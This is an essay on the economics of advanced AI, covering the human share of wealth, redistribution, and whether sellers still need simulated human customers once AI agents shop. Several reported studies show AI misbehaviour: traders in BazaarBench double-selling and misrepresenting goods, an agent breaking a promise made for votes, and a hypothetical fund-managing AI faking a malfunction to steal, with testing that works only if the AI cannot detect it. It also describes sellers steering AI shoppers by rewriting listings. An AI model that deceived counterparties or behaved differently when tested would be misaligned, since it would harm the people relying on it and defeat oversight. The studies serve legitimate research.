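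Official statistics might not show that people are worse off. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a scenario in which running AI agents uses up some of the economy's resources, leaving less for people to consume or reinvest. Measured GDP soars anyway because the agents carry out a huge number of transactions. But if agents add to output faster than they add to their own costs, human consumption rises too.

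We can't tell from the human share of the economy alone whether people are in trouble. Bostrom's argument holds for goods that machines can make more of, but it holds for land and other things in fixed supply only if people keep their claim to them.

### Would people keep paying other people?

Wages could keep money in human hands if people went on wanting things because a human made them. A concert with a human pianist is an example, since part of what the audience pays for is the pianist. Trammell shows with a simple formula that even a mild taste of this kind could be very powerful. Let a person's satisfaction be

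$$u = 10(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L})$$

where $K$ is the quantity of machine-made goods and $L$ the quantity of human work they enjoy. Machines can supply up to 10 points of satisfaction and humans only 1. But the number of humans is limited, so hold $L$ at 1 and let $K$ grow. If prices follow the satisfaction that one more unit brings, people spend about 12% of their budget on human work when $K$ is 2, about 52% when $K$ is 5 and about 99% when $K$ is 10. By then they have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing.

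Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share of income to approach zero in the long run. The formula treats machine-made goods as one product that people get tired of, but companies keep inventing new ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that singers would one day earn most of the country's income, because people could want only so many horses, yurts and cheeses. That prediction would have missed new products such as cars and smartphones. Human work also takes time to enjoy. People at a concert can't spend that hour on something else, and if machines offer something much better, they may not want to go even for free.

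Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, is more optimistic. He describes an experiment in which people bid more for an art print when it was the only copy. The increase was 44% for prints made by a human but only 21% for prints made by AI. Imas argues that people seek such exclusivity more as they get richer, and that it extends beyond art to work such as teaching, nursing and therapy, where the person is part of the service. Sectors like these already employ nearly 50 million Americans. He also cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of past shifts between sectors to people wanting different things as they grew richer.

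Trammell replied in the comments under the essay that rich people have probably spent a larger share of their money on human-made things than poor people since the Dark Ages, yet we still spend close to nothing on human performers, even though we are now hundreds of times richer. He argued that rich and poor households today choose from the same list of things to buy, so comparing them doesn't show how people will spend more money once AI has made that list much longer.

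That objection seems right about the long run, and Imas allows that labour's share of income may fall, though he claims it will remain substantial. *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter on work after artificial general intelligence, reaches the bleaker conclusion that humans may keep some inessential work but labour's share of GDP still converges to zero.

Even so, a taste for human work would slow the loss of ownership, which neither of them discusses. Money that one person pays another for a piano lesson stays in human hands. Suppose people consume 3% of their wealth a year, and two-thirds of that goes to other people for their work. Human wealth then loses only 1% a year to consumption, and the halving time rises from 23 years to 69. This would happen even if AI systems bought no human work. But people can't live on each other's services alone, so the human share would keep falling unless they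 also had income from outside.

### Taxes, shared ownership and separate markets

Redistribution could stop the fall in the human share. If consumption stays at 3% and governments tax AI-owned wealth at 1% a year and pay the proceeds to people, the human share settles at a third, which is the tax rate divided by the consumption rate. A tax of 3% or more would push the share back towards 100%.

Growiec and colleagues argue that once AI can do every essential task, a tax on the use of AI software would raise almost nothing, because physical capital such as chips and robots would be the scarce input and almost all income would go to its owners. They favour either taxing capital to fund a universal basic income that rises with capital income, or universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. But they warn that owners could move their capital abroad unless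 countries coordinated.

Imas also favours broad ownership through a public fund that pays dividends to citizens, like Alaska's, and adds that people shouldn't be able to sell their stakes. Otherwise some would sell in an emergency or fall for a scam, and be left with neither wages nor capital. But even with a ban on sales, the fund's share of the world's wealth would shrink, like that of any other human fortune, if citizens spent its dividends while AI principals reinvested theirs. A right to a fixed fraction of all capital, including capital owned by AI systems, wouldn't have this problem.

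Any of these policies needs a government that is willing and able to enforce it, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt we could count on having one. Governments have served their citizens partly because they needed citizens' work and taxes, and a state funded by AI profits would need both much less. Companies that grew rich by replacing people could also use the money to influence the law. That is a strong reason to settle the rules while humans still own nearly everything, which is also when their share falls most slowly.

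Another idea is to keep the AI economy separate from the human one. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, call an agent economy permeable if it and the human economy can affect each other, and impermeable if it is sealed off. They worry mostly about financial risks. In the 2010 flash crash, trading programs reacting to each other helped set off a sudden market collapse, and agents that trade faster than people can follow might do the same on a larger scale. A separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, could keep a crash from spreading to the human economy.

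Tomašev and colleagues think a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, because its agents couldn't do anything for people or ordinary businesses. That is true for AI delegates, but AI principals could find a sealed economy useful if it supplied the compute and energy they needed. Tomašev and colleagues also expect a permeable economy by default, because many companies and governments would have to cooperate to seal one, and any of them could open a gap.

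Separate currencies wouldn't protect people from the scarcity that worries Korinek, either. Two economies with different currencies can still compete for the same power station, and the one that offers more steel or chips will get the electricity. Korinek suggests addressing this with a "human reservation", in which the law would set aside certain property rights for humans. People could then keep enough land and energy to live on, however small their share of everything else became.

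## If the other party is an AI, does anyone still need to simulate a human?

If software did most of the buying in an economy, a shop's service agent would mostly talk to other software. Developers now try these agents on simulated customers like Yusuf Rossi partly because nobody can copy a person and try the same conversation on the copy. An AI customer is a program, so the shop could run that program instead of a simulation.

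*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that researchers can duplicate an AI, wipe its memory between runs or read its code, which they can't do with a person. A tester could send the same shopping agent through the same return a thousand times, with no memory of earlier attempts, then change one of the shop's rules and repeat the test. The copy behaves as the real AI customer does, while a simulated human only approximates a real person. On this argument, the shop doesn't need to simulate Rossi once his agent deals with the shop for him.

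### What a copy is worth

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, analyzed when it is worth running the other party's AI before dealing with it. In their example, Alice has $100,000 in the bank and considers letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI works honestly, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble could instruct the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Alice can't tell which the AI will do, so she leaves her money in the bank and both sides miss out. Bobble then gives her part of the AI's source code, and for $7,000 she can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sealed environment and see what it would do.

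If Alice always paid for this test, Bobble would always be honest and her $7,000 would be a waste. If she never paid, Bobble would steal. Between these extremes the game has an equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour. Let $d$ be the chance that Bobble cheats. The test saves Alice 100,000 dollars whenever Bobble cheats, so it is worth exactly its cost $c$ when

$$100{,}000 \times d = c$$

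At a cost of $7,000, Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Alice runs the test five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly. On average she ends up $16,250 better off than if she had walked away, and Bobble ends up $25,000 better off. (Another equilibrium, in which Bobble cheats so often that Alice walks away, still exists.)

A cheaper test makes Bobble more honest, but it doesn't make Alice test more often. If the test cost $1,000, Bobble would cheat 1% of the time and Alice would still test five times out of six. She would never buy the test at a price above $20,000, and she couldn't buy it for a human fund manager at any price.

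The result holds only if the AI doesn't know it is in a test, or can't act on that knowledge, and if the copy makes the same choice as the original. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) notes that an AI might use a source of randomness that the tester can't predict. That would be a serious problem for Alice, who needs to know what the AI will do with her money this time. It matters less to a shop testing its returns desk, because the shop mostly needs to know how conversations usually go and can run the copy many times to find out.

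### When the shop can't get a copy

Bobble shares its code because it would otherwise have no customer, but other companies may have good reasons to refuse. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, only the side that runs the simulation benefits. Haggling over the price of a keyboard is close to zero-sum. If Rossi's agent is instructed to pay no more than $270, Rossi would be foolish to let the shop practice negotiating with a copy of it.

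The shop may still be able to rent the language model that the buyer's agent runs on. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and sent models to buy from it. Each page showed eight products from real Amazon listings in two rows of four. For each of eight kinds of product, they generated 500 pages with random changes to the positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure how much each affected the choice.

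The models tended to choose products with higher ratings and lower prices, as people do, but a product's position on the page also strongly affected their choices. The estimates imply that if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would pick the one at the top left about 37% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would pick it about 11% of the time, slightly less than the 12.5% expected by chance, because it favored the middle columns. Telling a model to ignore position made no significant difference.

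A seller can exploit such habits without simulating anyone. Allouah and colleagues gave an AI agent data on competitors' sales and had it rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the AI shoppers. One round of rewriting significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopper. This is good evidence for the copying argument, because the seller could tune its listings on the same models that would later buy from it.

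However, an AI shopper's preferences can change when its model is updated. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row. Sellers who had tuned their pages to the preview would have had to start again. They also might not know which model a customer's agent was using, or what the customer had told it.

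Simulating AI agents can be expensive even with full access to the model. A population of 17 agents making 100 decisions each requires 1,700 calls to a language model. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) reports trying to replace those calls with a small statistical model fitted to the agents' behaviour. The small model predicted that agents would do nothing in some situations where the language model acted, so the researchers had to revise it and try again on 44 new runs. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) gives a general method for fitting a cheap model to real decisions by language models and then using it to simulate a much larger society.

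*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) includes tests on a network of 10,000 agents in which substitutes replace anywhere from none to all of the agents. The paper distinguishes predicting an agent's decisions from acting in its place. A substitute might predict most of an agent's recorded decisions correctly and still go wrong when it has to act for itself, because one bad decision leads to situations the real agent would never have faced.

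Secrecy, updates and cost are therefore all still reasons to simulate customers after the customers become AI systems. But in each case the tester wants a simulated AI. A shop that can't get access to Rossi's agent needs a good guess at how that agent behaves, and a model of Rossi's own typing would be little help.

### Simulated customers already behave like software

Today's simulated humans may be better at imitating AI agents than at imitating people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people played the customers in the 165 shop and airline tasks of τ-bench, the benchmark that Rossi comes from. Three people did each task, always with the same GPT-5.2 agent, and 31 language models then played the same customers. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 100 on its similarity to the people, averaging six measures that covered how it wrote, how much information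 it gave at once, how it dealt with uncertainty and errors, how often the agent succeeded with it, and how it rated the agent afterwards. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other in the same way scored 92.7.

The simulators were wordier and more polite than people. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Polite language appeared in 15% of people's messages and 49% of GPT-4o's. A typical person might ask for help with a return, give only a first name, and wait for the next question. A simulator was more likely to give the full name, email address, order number and purchase date straight away. People also complained when things went wrong, while simulators tended to suggest another approach. These differences make the agent's job easier. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and as much as 77.8% of the time with some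 simulators.

The simulators also rated the conversation more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1, which the researchers examined most closely, gave the agent ratings that were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop tasks. They had first run a GPT-4o agent five times on every task with a simulated customer. They then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the simulated success rate was 50% by design. With American participants, the same agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

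Those averages look close only because large errors cancelled out. On the tasks that the agent had never completed with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On the tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Across all six levels of difficulty, the simulated and human rates differed by 15.1 percentage points on average. Some of that difference is probably chance, since five attempts give only a rough measure of a task's difficulty, and an agent that fails all five might succeed on a sixth.

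The error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that chance in the choice of tasks can't easily explain. The agent also succeeded with a smaller share of the second group, 39.4% compared with 50.6%. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They traced 62% of the failures with people to the customer alone, compared with 40% of the failures with simulators.

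Simulators are improving. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes an automated search that repeatedly rewrote a program for generating customer personalities, favouring versions whose conversations resembled real ones and covered a similar range of behaviour. Human judges took these customers for people 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as ordinary simulators. Training agents on them raised task success with real users by 23%. The gap between simulated and real customers is therefore probably not permanent, although closing it takes extra work and real conversations for comparison.

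If the customer is an AI delegate, much of that work may be unnecessary. Simulators' long, polite messages with every order number in place imitate Rossi poorly, but they probably resemble what Rossi's agent would send. A developer who has trained a service agent on ordinary simulators may have prepared it for AI customers by accident. This is an inference, because neither of the comparisons with people used a real shopping agent as the customer. A delegate might also reveal less than a simulator, for example about how much its user is willing to pay. And the position effects that Allouah and colleagues found suggest that one language model's behavior only roughly predicts another's. Still, the traits that simulators find hardest to copy, such as impatience and half-remembered details, would stop mattering to the shop once its customers delegated.

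### The person behind the agent

Rossi's exchange could take place in three ways:

| Customer | Who talks to the shop | What the shop can test on | Whose goals decide whether it went well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Rossi | A language model playing Rossi | Rossi's |
| AI delegate | Rossi's agent | The agent, or a model like it | Rossi's |
| AI principal | An AI buying for itself | The AI, or a model like it | The AI's |

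The copying argument applies to how a delegate converses, but not to its goals, which come from the person it represents. The shop can run Rossi's agent as often as it likes, but the agent won't do anything sensible until someone tells it what Rossi wants.

Simulated markets for AI delegates are full of invented people for this reason. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, set up a market where AI agents order restaurant meals or hire contractors from other AI agents that act for the businesses. The smaller version has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 and 300. A program creates each customer by picking one to three items and one or two extras, and a language model turns the list into a request. One customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Nobody plays this customer in a conversation. The simulated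 human is just a request and a formula for the benefit, $U$, that the customer gets from an order:

$$U = V \times F - P$$

$V$ is the value of meeting the customer's wishes, which Bansal and colleagues set at twice the average price of the items. $F$ is 1 if the order meets every wish and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is the price paid. Suppose flautas cost $11 on average, so that $V$ is $22. An agent that finds them for $10 at a restaurant with both extras gives its customer a benefit of $12. If the restaurant has no live music, $F$ is 0 and the customer is $10 worse off.

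The agents often did poorly by this measure. When several businesses sent offers, agents accepted the first one between 60% and 100% of the time, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. When agents saw 100 search results rather than three, the total benefit to customers in the larger restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Neither result would count as a failure if the market contained only agents, because no one would have wanted live music or a lower price.

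A description of the customer can also change how an agent talks. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had AI buyers discuss wireless headphones with a seller's agent. Some buyers had no budget, only a description of a person, such as a consultant who travelled often and needed the headphones for long flights and client calls. Others had only a maximum price and instructions to keep it secret. The study used six price levels, from $50 to $500, and ran 60 conversations at each level for each kind of buyer, 720 in all. Another AI then read each conversation and guessed the most the buyer would pay.

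When the buyer agent had a personal description, the guess rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar the person would pay. When the agent had a secret budget instead, the guess rose by only 21 cents. Even after Alavi and Nozari deleted everything in the conversations that revealed who the person was, the guesses still rose by 93 cents per dollar, because the agent's questions and hesitations revealed the price level. Alavi and Nozari had written each description to suggest a particular price level, so the experiment shows that an agent passes on what its description implies. A real person's description might imply the wrong price level. The experiment also suggests that a seller who practised on agents with no person behind them would meet much the same generic shopper every time.

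*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) used both copied agents and invented people. Its second-hand market has 100 AI traders, each with a persona, items to sell with a minimum price, and something to buy with a maximum price. The items come from a public sample of eBay listings, and a language model wrote a persona to match each set. Wang and colleagues ran three such markets for 30 simulated days and saved them. They then made 15 copies of each market and ran each copy for another week. In each copy, one of five models took over the same 20 traders under one of three sets of instructions.

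Across the 45 runs, a tester could change the model or its instructions while keeping the starting point fixed, which nobody could do with human traders. Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. In 15.4% of the deals where one of the 20 traders was the seller, the platform recorded a completed sale even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. When the instructions told the traders to exploit others, that share rose to 33.4%, and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Average weekly earnings per trader rose from $20 to $33.

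But whether this cheating was profitable depends on what a person would do when the goods arrived, and no people received goods in this market. Wang and colleagues assumed that a buyer who inspected a faulty or missing item would always notice the problem and refuse to complete the purchase. On that assumption, dishonest traders earned $18.18 a week and ordinary ones $17.65, so nearly all the profit from cheating disappeared. This rule is a very crude simulated human, and it changed the economic result more than the instruction to cheat did. Real buyers miss some faults and tolerate others, so a better model of them would be useful even in a market where they never send a message.

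### Longer chains and a different test

Some AI systems sell to other AI systems that serve people. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which users choose among AI models that answer questions, and the models choose among search services. A search service could test itself on the models that buy from it, but those models would be passing on questions from people, so the service would also need to know what people tend to ask.

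The experiment covers only the users' side of this market. Ten simulated users sent questions to up to seven models and gradually shifted towards those that had answered them correctly. If users had divided their questions in proportion to the models' accuracy on a standard test, Qwen3 would have received about 29% of the traffic. In the second half of one run, it received 57.8%. The simulated users had no personality or conversation, only a list of preferences that changed after each right or wrong answer. Even so, their choices concentrated traffic in a way that testing each model alone would not have shown.

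Rossi also has to talk to his own agent. Bansal and colleagues say that a customer's agent should ask questions to clarify what its user wants, although in their experiments the request is already complete. The company that makes Rossi's agent would therefore still want simulated people who forget to mention the thermostat. The company would also face the problem with dialects. A speaker of African American Vernacular English might get better service from the shop if an agent wrote the messages, but only if the agent had understood the request.

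Someone also has to judge whether Rossi is happy with the result, and a database check may not be enough. In the comparison of 31 simulators with people, human participants judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failures. Real customers would probably be less forgiving, because the participants were only playing customers and wouldn't have to live with a wrong order. But participants also rated a third of the conversations that the check had passed as failures or only partial successes. Current simulators are too generous as judges, so a developer of AI delegates would gain the most from a simulated human that was better at judging satisfaction.

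### When nobody is behind the agent

A test of an AI principal could look very different. *AI Agent Economics* distinguishes its subject from the simulation of humans, and its agents have no personas or customers. The experiments took place in 24 small worlds that ran for up to 25 days, each with six identical agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models. Every agent started with 38 units of energy. It used 3 units a day to keep running and 0.08 for each call to its language model, so it would run out in less than two weeks if it earned nothing. It could earn 14, 22 or 34 units by solving a cybersecurity puzzle, but there were only three puzzles a day. An agent was eliminated when its energy reached zero.

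In an earlier trial world with no puzzles to solve, the agents sent each other 76 public messages and transferred no energy. In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, which had puzzles, they made 86 transfers. Of these, 34 went to agents that didn't have enough energy for the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients were still running after the charge. Agents also lent each other energy and traded votes for work. In one world, an agent promised another a puzzle in exchange for support in an election. After winning, it gave the puzzles to others, and it later admitted breaking the promise.

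The researchers then tested what kept this economy going. Removing the instruction to survive made little difference. In four worlds, they made running out of energy have no effect. Transfers fell to 1, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where energy mattered, and no agent rescued another. Agents still competed for the puzzles, with 89 contested elections. Their dealings therefore depended heavily on what the energy did for them, and the researchers could study this without inventing any human wishes.

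These agents aren't full AI principals. The researchers paid for the computing power, decided what energy was for and included elections in the design. The promise-breaking politician also sounds rather human, perhaps because the models learned from human writing. But the experiment shows that a firm selling to AI principals would need to test with copies of the buyers, their balances and the consequences of running out. A seller of computing power could offer those copies different prices and see which they accepted. It would have no reason to add Rossi, because the result wouldn't depend on him.

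Sellers can leave simulated humans out of their tests only when the customer is an AI principal, buying for itself. When the customer is an AI delegate, the simulated human no longer appears in the shop's chat window but is still needed for the agent's instructions, its maker's tests and the judgement of whether the purchase was any good. Even an AI principal would need simulated customers if it sold keyboards to people. And as long as nearly all AI customers are delegates, as they seem to be today, a shop that modelled only how agents talk would have little idea what those agents had come to buy.

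## Does a smaller human share of the economy mean fewer simulated humans?

A smaller human share of the economy does not necessarily mean fewer simulated humans. Total human spending can grow while the human share falls, and firms that sell to people could then have reason to simulate more of them.

A simple formula separates the human share from the number of simulated humans. Let $S$ be the amount people spend in a year, whether they shop themselves or send an AI delegate. Let $f$ be the fraction of that amount that sellers, including the makers of AI delegates, put into simulated humans. Let $c$ be the cost of one episode, such as a conversation with a simulated customer. The number of episodes is then

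$$N = \frac{S \times f}{c}$$

The examples here are simplified, and their numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Suppose people spend $20 trillion this year, sellers put a millionth of that into simulation, and an episode costs 10 cents. Sellers then run 200 million episodes. Suppose also that the economy grows by 20% a year while the human share of spending falls by 5% a year. After ten years, the human share is about 60% of its starting level, but the economy is 6.2 times as large, so people spend 3.7 times as much. If sellers still spend a millionth of their sales on simulation and an episode costs a tenth as much, they run 7.4 billion episodes, about 37 times as many as before.

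No large economy has grown by 20% a year for a decade, but the number of episodes can rise without the economy growing that fast. The table compares that example with three others. In all four, the cost of an episode falls to a tenth of its starting level over ten years.

| Ten-year example | Human share of spending | Human spending | Fraction spent on simulation | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
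| Economy grows 20% a year, human share falls 5% a year | 0.60× | 3.7× | Same | 37× |
| Economy grows 3% a year, human share falls 5% a year | 0.60× | 0.80× | Same | 8× |
| Economy grows 5% a year, human share falls 30% a year | 0.03× | 0.05× | Same | 0.46× |
| As in the first row, but sellers mostly stop simulating people | 0.60× | 3.7× | One-fiftieth | 0.74× |

In the second row, people spend less than they did at the start, but sellers still run eight times as many episodes because each one costs so much less. The number of episodes falls only if spending on simulation shrinks faster than the cost of an episode.

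For that to happen, people would have to lose 97% of their share in a decade, as in the third row. In the earlier example, AI principals that reinvested everything reduced the human share of wealth by at most 3% a year. A collapse that fast would need some other cause, such as wages disappearing with nothing to replace them.

The fourth row seems more likely, because shops could switch to testing on copies of their customers' AI delegates even if humans owned everything. The switch to delegates may therefore affect the number of simulated customers more than the human share of the economy does.

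### How fast are episodes getting cheaper?

A tenfold drop in ten years is slow by recent standards. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a hard science exam for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about $0.0004. The decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year once a level of performance is two years old, but even then a tenfold drop takes only about 18 months.

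Playing a customer isn't one of the five benchmarks, and developers may not be content with a fixed level of quality. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) instead tracks prices per token, the small unit of text that AI companies use for billing. These prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. At those rates, they would fall about 550-fold and 90-fold, respectively, over ten years. These were the only classes whose prices halved faster than every two years, so a developer who always used one of the best models to play Yusuf Rossi would save less.

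Better simulated humans can also take more computation to run. Suh and colleagues tested their fine-tuned simulator in several sizes. According to AI judges, an assistant trained with the 14-billion-parameter version beat the untrained original 68% of the time. A 32-billion-parameter version raised that to 75%, but it takes roughly 2.3 times as much computation per token. Larger simulators didn't always produce better assistants. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters made no significant difference, and neither did enlarging a simulator that merely role-played a user.

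A small model built for the job can simulate people more realistically than a large general one. *MIMESIS* compares the same agent's success rates with different simulated customers on τ-bench, Rossi's benchmark. The agent's success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with real people for every simulator trained to imitate people, but differed by at least 14.9 points for every off-the-shelf model. The MIMESIS simulator has only 9 billion parameters. For now, making simulators more realistic probably won't cancel the fall in prices.

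A shortage of computing power might mean fewer simulated humans. *Is a compute crunch coming*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, warns that demand for agents could drive up the price of the most capable models while everyday users move to smaller ones. Supply is also growing quickly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the amount of agent work the world's AI chips could run grew 4.6-fold in the year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If simulated humans had kept a constant share of that capacity, the human share of the economy would have had to fall by 78% that year to cancel the growth.

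Simulated customers would need very little of the available computing capacity. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. If a conversation takes five minutes, one simulated customer running around the clock could have about 105,000 a year. The 7.4 billion episodes in the first example would therefore require about 70,000 simulated customers, plus as many agents to serve them. Sellers are much more likely to stop because more episodes wouldn't be useful than because they lack chips.

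### Would sellers run more episodes just because they are cheap?

If a constant fraction of sales goes to simulation, a tenfold drop in cost means ten times as many episodes. But a shop that already has all the tests it wants could keep the savings. *State of AI* (2026) studies 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. It finds that demand for AI is inelastic overall, meaning that a price cut raises use by less than the same proportion. It also finds exceptions, where certain fast models became very cheap and people used them for so many more tasks that total consumption rose sharply.

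According to the study, demand is most price-sensitive among hobbyists and in developers' automated pipelines. Tests with simulated customers usually run in such pipelines, so the number of tests probably responds to price more than most uses of AI do. Even so, it might grow less than proportionally as prices fall. If a tenfold drop in cost only tripled the number of episodes, the 37-fold rise in the first example would shrink to about 11-fold.

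### Testing depends on products more than sales

A shop doesn't need a simulated customer for every real one. Testing an agent eight times on each of τ-bench's 165 tasks takes 1,320 conversations. A developer who tested a new version this way every week would run about 69,000 conversations a year, whether the agent served a thousand people or a million.

Repeating a task soon stops turning up new problems. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, counted the airline tasks that an agent failed at least once. The count was 32 with one conversation per task, 37 with two and 40 with four. It was still 40 with six, although total token use had grown from 203,000 with one conversation per task to 1.1 million.

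Nakash and colleagues got more out of each conversation by saving its state before every customer message. They could then return to a promising point, change the customer's reply and continue from there. In one conversation, a customer had no proof of travel insurance, and the agent refused to cancel a booking, as the rules required. When the customer gave an insurance confirmation number instead, the agent cancelled the booking even though the airline's records showed no insurance. Running one full conversation and two partial ones per task exposed failures in 40 tasks and used 473,000 tokens, less than half as many as six full conversations. Six full conversations and eight partial ones exposed failures in 46 tasks. Testers therefore gain more from varying the customer's behavior than from repeating it, and they don't need a whole conversation each time.

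Sales still matter somewhat, because a rare fault costs a large shop more than a small one. Suppose that a fault spoils a fraction $p$ of conversations and would cost the shop an amount $L$ over a year if nobody caught it. After $n$ simulated conversations, the chance that testers have missed it is about $e^{-pn}$. The expected loss plus the cost of testing is then $Le^{-pn} + cn$, which is lowest when

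$$n = \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{pL}{c}$$

If a shop takes 10 million orders a year and a fault spoils one in 1,000, at $50 each, the fault would cost $500,000 a year. The shop should run about 7,800 simulated conversations if each costs 20 cents. If its sales then grow 3.7-fold and the cost of a conversation falls tenfold, as in the first example, the best number rises by 46%, to about 11,400. The constant-fraction formula gave a 37-fold rise for the same changes.

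Testing shrinks just as slowly. If the shop's sales fell to 5% of their old level, roughly as in the third row of the table, and conversations became ten times cheaper, the shop should still run about 7,100 of them. This calculation is crude because it covers only one fault, which the shop can repair for free. But it shows why testing for one product could stay fairly steady through large changes in human spending.

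Total testing then depends mainly on how many products there are. If people spend their extra money at the same few shops, the number of simulated customers hardly changes, but if that money supports ten times as many shops, each with its own agent and rules, the number rises about tenfold. AI could increase the number of products by making new ones cheap to develop, perhaps even software for one household, although a product that small might not justify any tests.

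Better agents can also need more testing. Testers need 29 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one in ten, but about 3,000 if it affects one in 1,000. In the example, a fault ten times rarer would raise the best number of test conversations from 7,800 to about 32,000. A fault a hundred times rarer would cost the shop too little to be worth looking for at 20 cents a conversation. Demand for simulated customers could therefore rise as agents improve, then drop sharply once agents hardly ever fail.

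### Surveys and training have limits too

How well simulated survey respondents imitate people limits how many are useful. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which 40% of real people would say yes to a question but 60% of simulated people do. With a handful of simulated answers, the margin of error is wide enough to include the true figure, but with more than about 18 it narrows around 60% and excludes 40%. Buying more answers, even a million, would make a market researcher's estimate more precise without making it more accurate.

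Huang and colleagues choose how many simulated answers to use by testing the simulator on similar questions that real people have already answered. They pick the largest sample whose margins of error still include the human result often enough. Under certain assumptions, that sample size also measures how many real people the simulator is equivalent to. Lower prices don't raise that number, so a researcher with money to spare would do better to improve the simulator or ask about more products.

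More training also stops helping after a point. Suh and colleagues trained each assistant only until its average score on a separate set of conversations levelled off. A developer who trains one assistant this way needs no extra episodes when the assistant gains a million users, but will probably need to train again when a new underlying model comes out.

Some of the practice may carry over to new tasks. The agents that did better after training with the *MIMESIS* simulator were tested with nine simulated users they had never met, in eight environments, three of which were new to them. A company opening a second shop might therefore start with an agent that already knows how to deal with impatient or forgetful customers, and train it only on the new shop's rules. It is unclear how many fewer training episodes the agent would need, because the experiment compared scores and did not measure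 how much practice a new task requires.

Training can take less computation without using fewer simulated people. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, the computation for a training run fell by more than half, from 5.48 × 10¹⁹ operations to 2.45 × 10¹⁹, when the simulated user's own ratings served as the reward. The assistant trained this way met 41.4% of the requirements on a test of real requests, compared with 41.1% when a separate judge did the rating. The developer could use the savings to train a second assistant or keep the money.

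These limits make the 37-fold rise look too high for any one product. It could still be too low for the economy as a whole if the number of AI products grows quickly. Either way, a falling human share is weak evidence that the number of simulated humans will fall.

### What if people spend nothing?

When human spending is zero, the first formula gives zero episodes at any price. Simulation for a particular product would stop before then. In the shop example, searching for a one-in-1,000 fault is no longer worthwhile below about 4,000 orders a year, or below 400 if a conversation costs 2 cents. The last few human customers might therefore get a service that nobody had tested on simulated people.

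But people who spend nothing may still receive goods and services. For instance, a government with income from AI-owned companies could provide free medical care through an AI system, and could use simulated patients to test whether real patients would understand the system's questions. The formula should therefore count spending on people's behalf as well as spending by people. Humans could also still give AI systems some of their instructions after losing their share of spending, and developers might then simulate the people who give those instructions.

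Other motives don't depend on anyone selling to people. Machines might go on using systems built for people, developers might need models of human judgement to keep AI tied to human wishes, and AI principals might have reasons of their own to simulate humans. If $R$ is the number of episodes that these motives produce, the total becomes

$$N = \frac{S \times f}{c} + R$$

If humans spend nothing, only $R$ is left. Its size doesn't depend on the economics of selling to people, and an AI principal with enough computing power and a reason to simulate humans could make it larger than the total number of commercial episodes ever was.

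## Would systems built for people keep simulated people in use?

Even an economy with no human customers would start with systems that people had designed for each other. Its websites would have menus and buttons, its contracts would be in English or Chinese, and its banks would ask for a passport. Replacing these systems would be expensive, so AI systems might keep using them for a long time. This might give them a reason to simulate people even if they sold nothing to humans.

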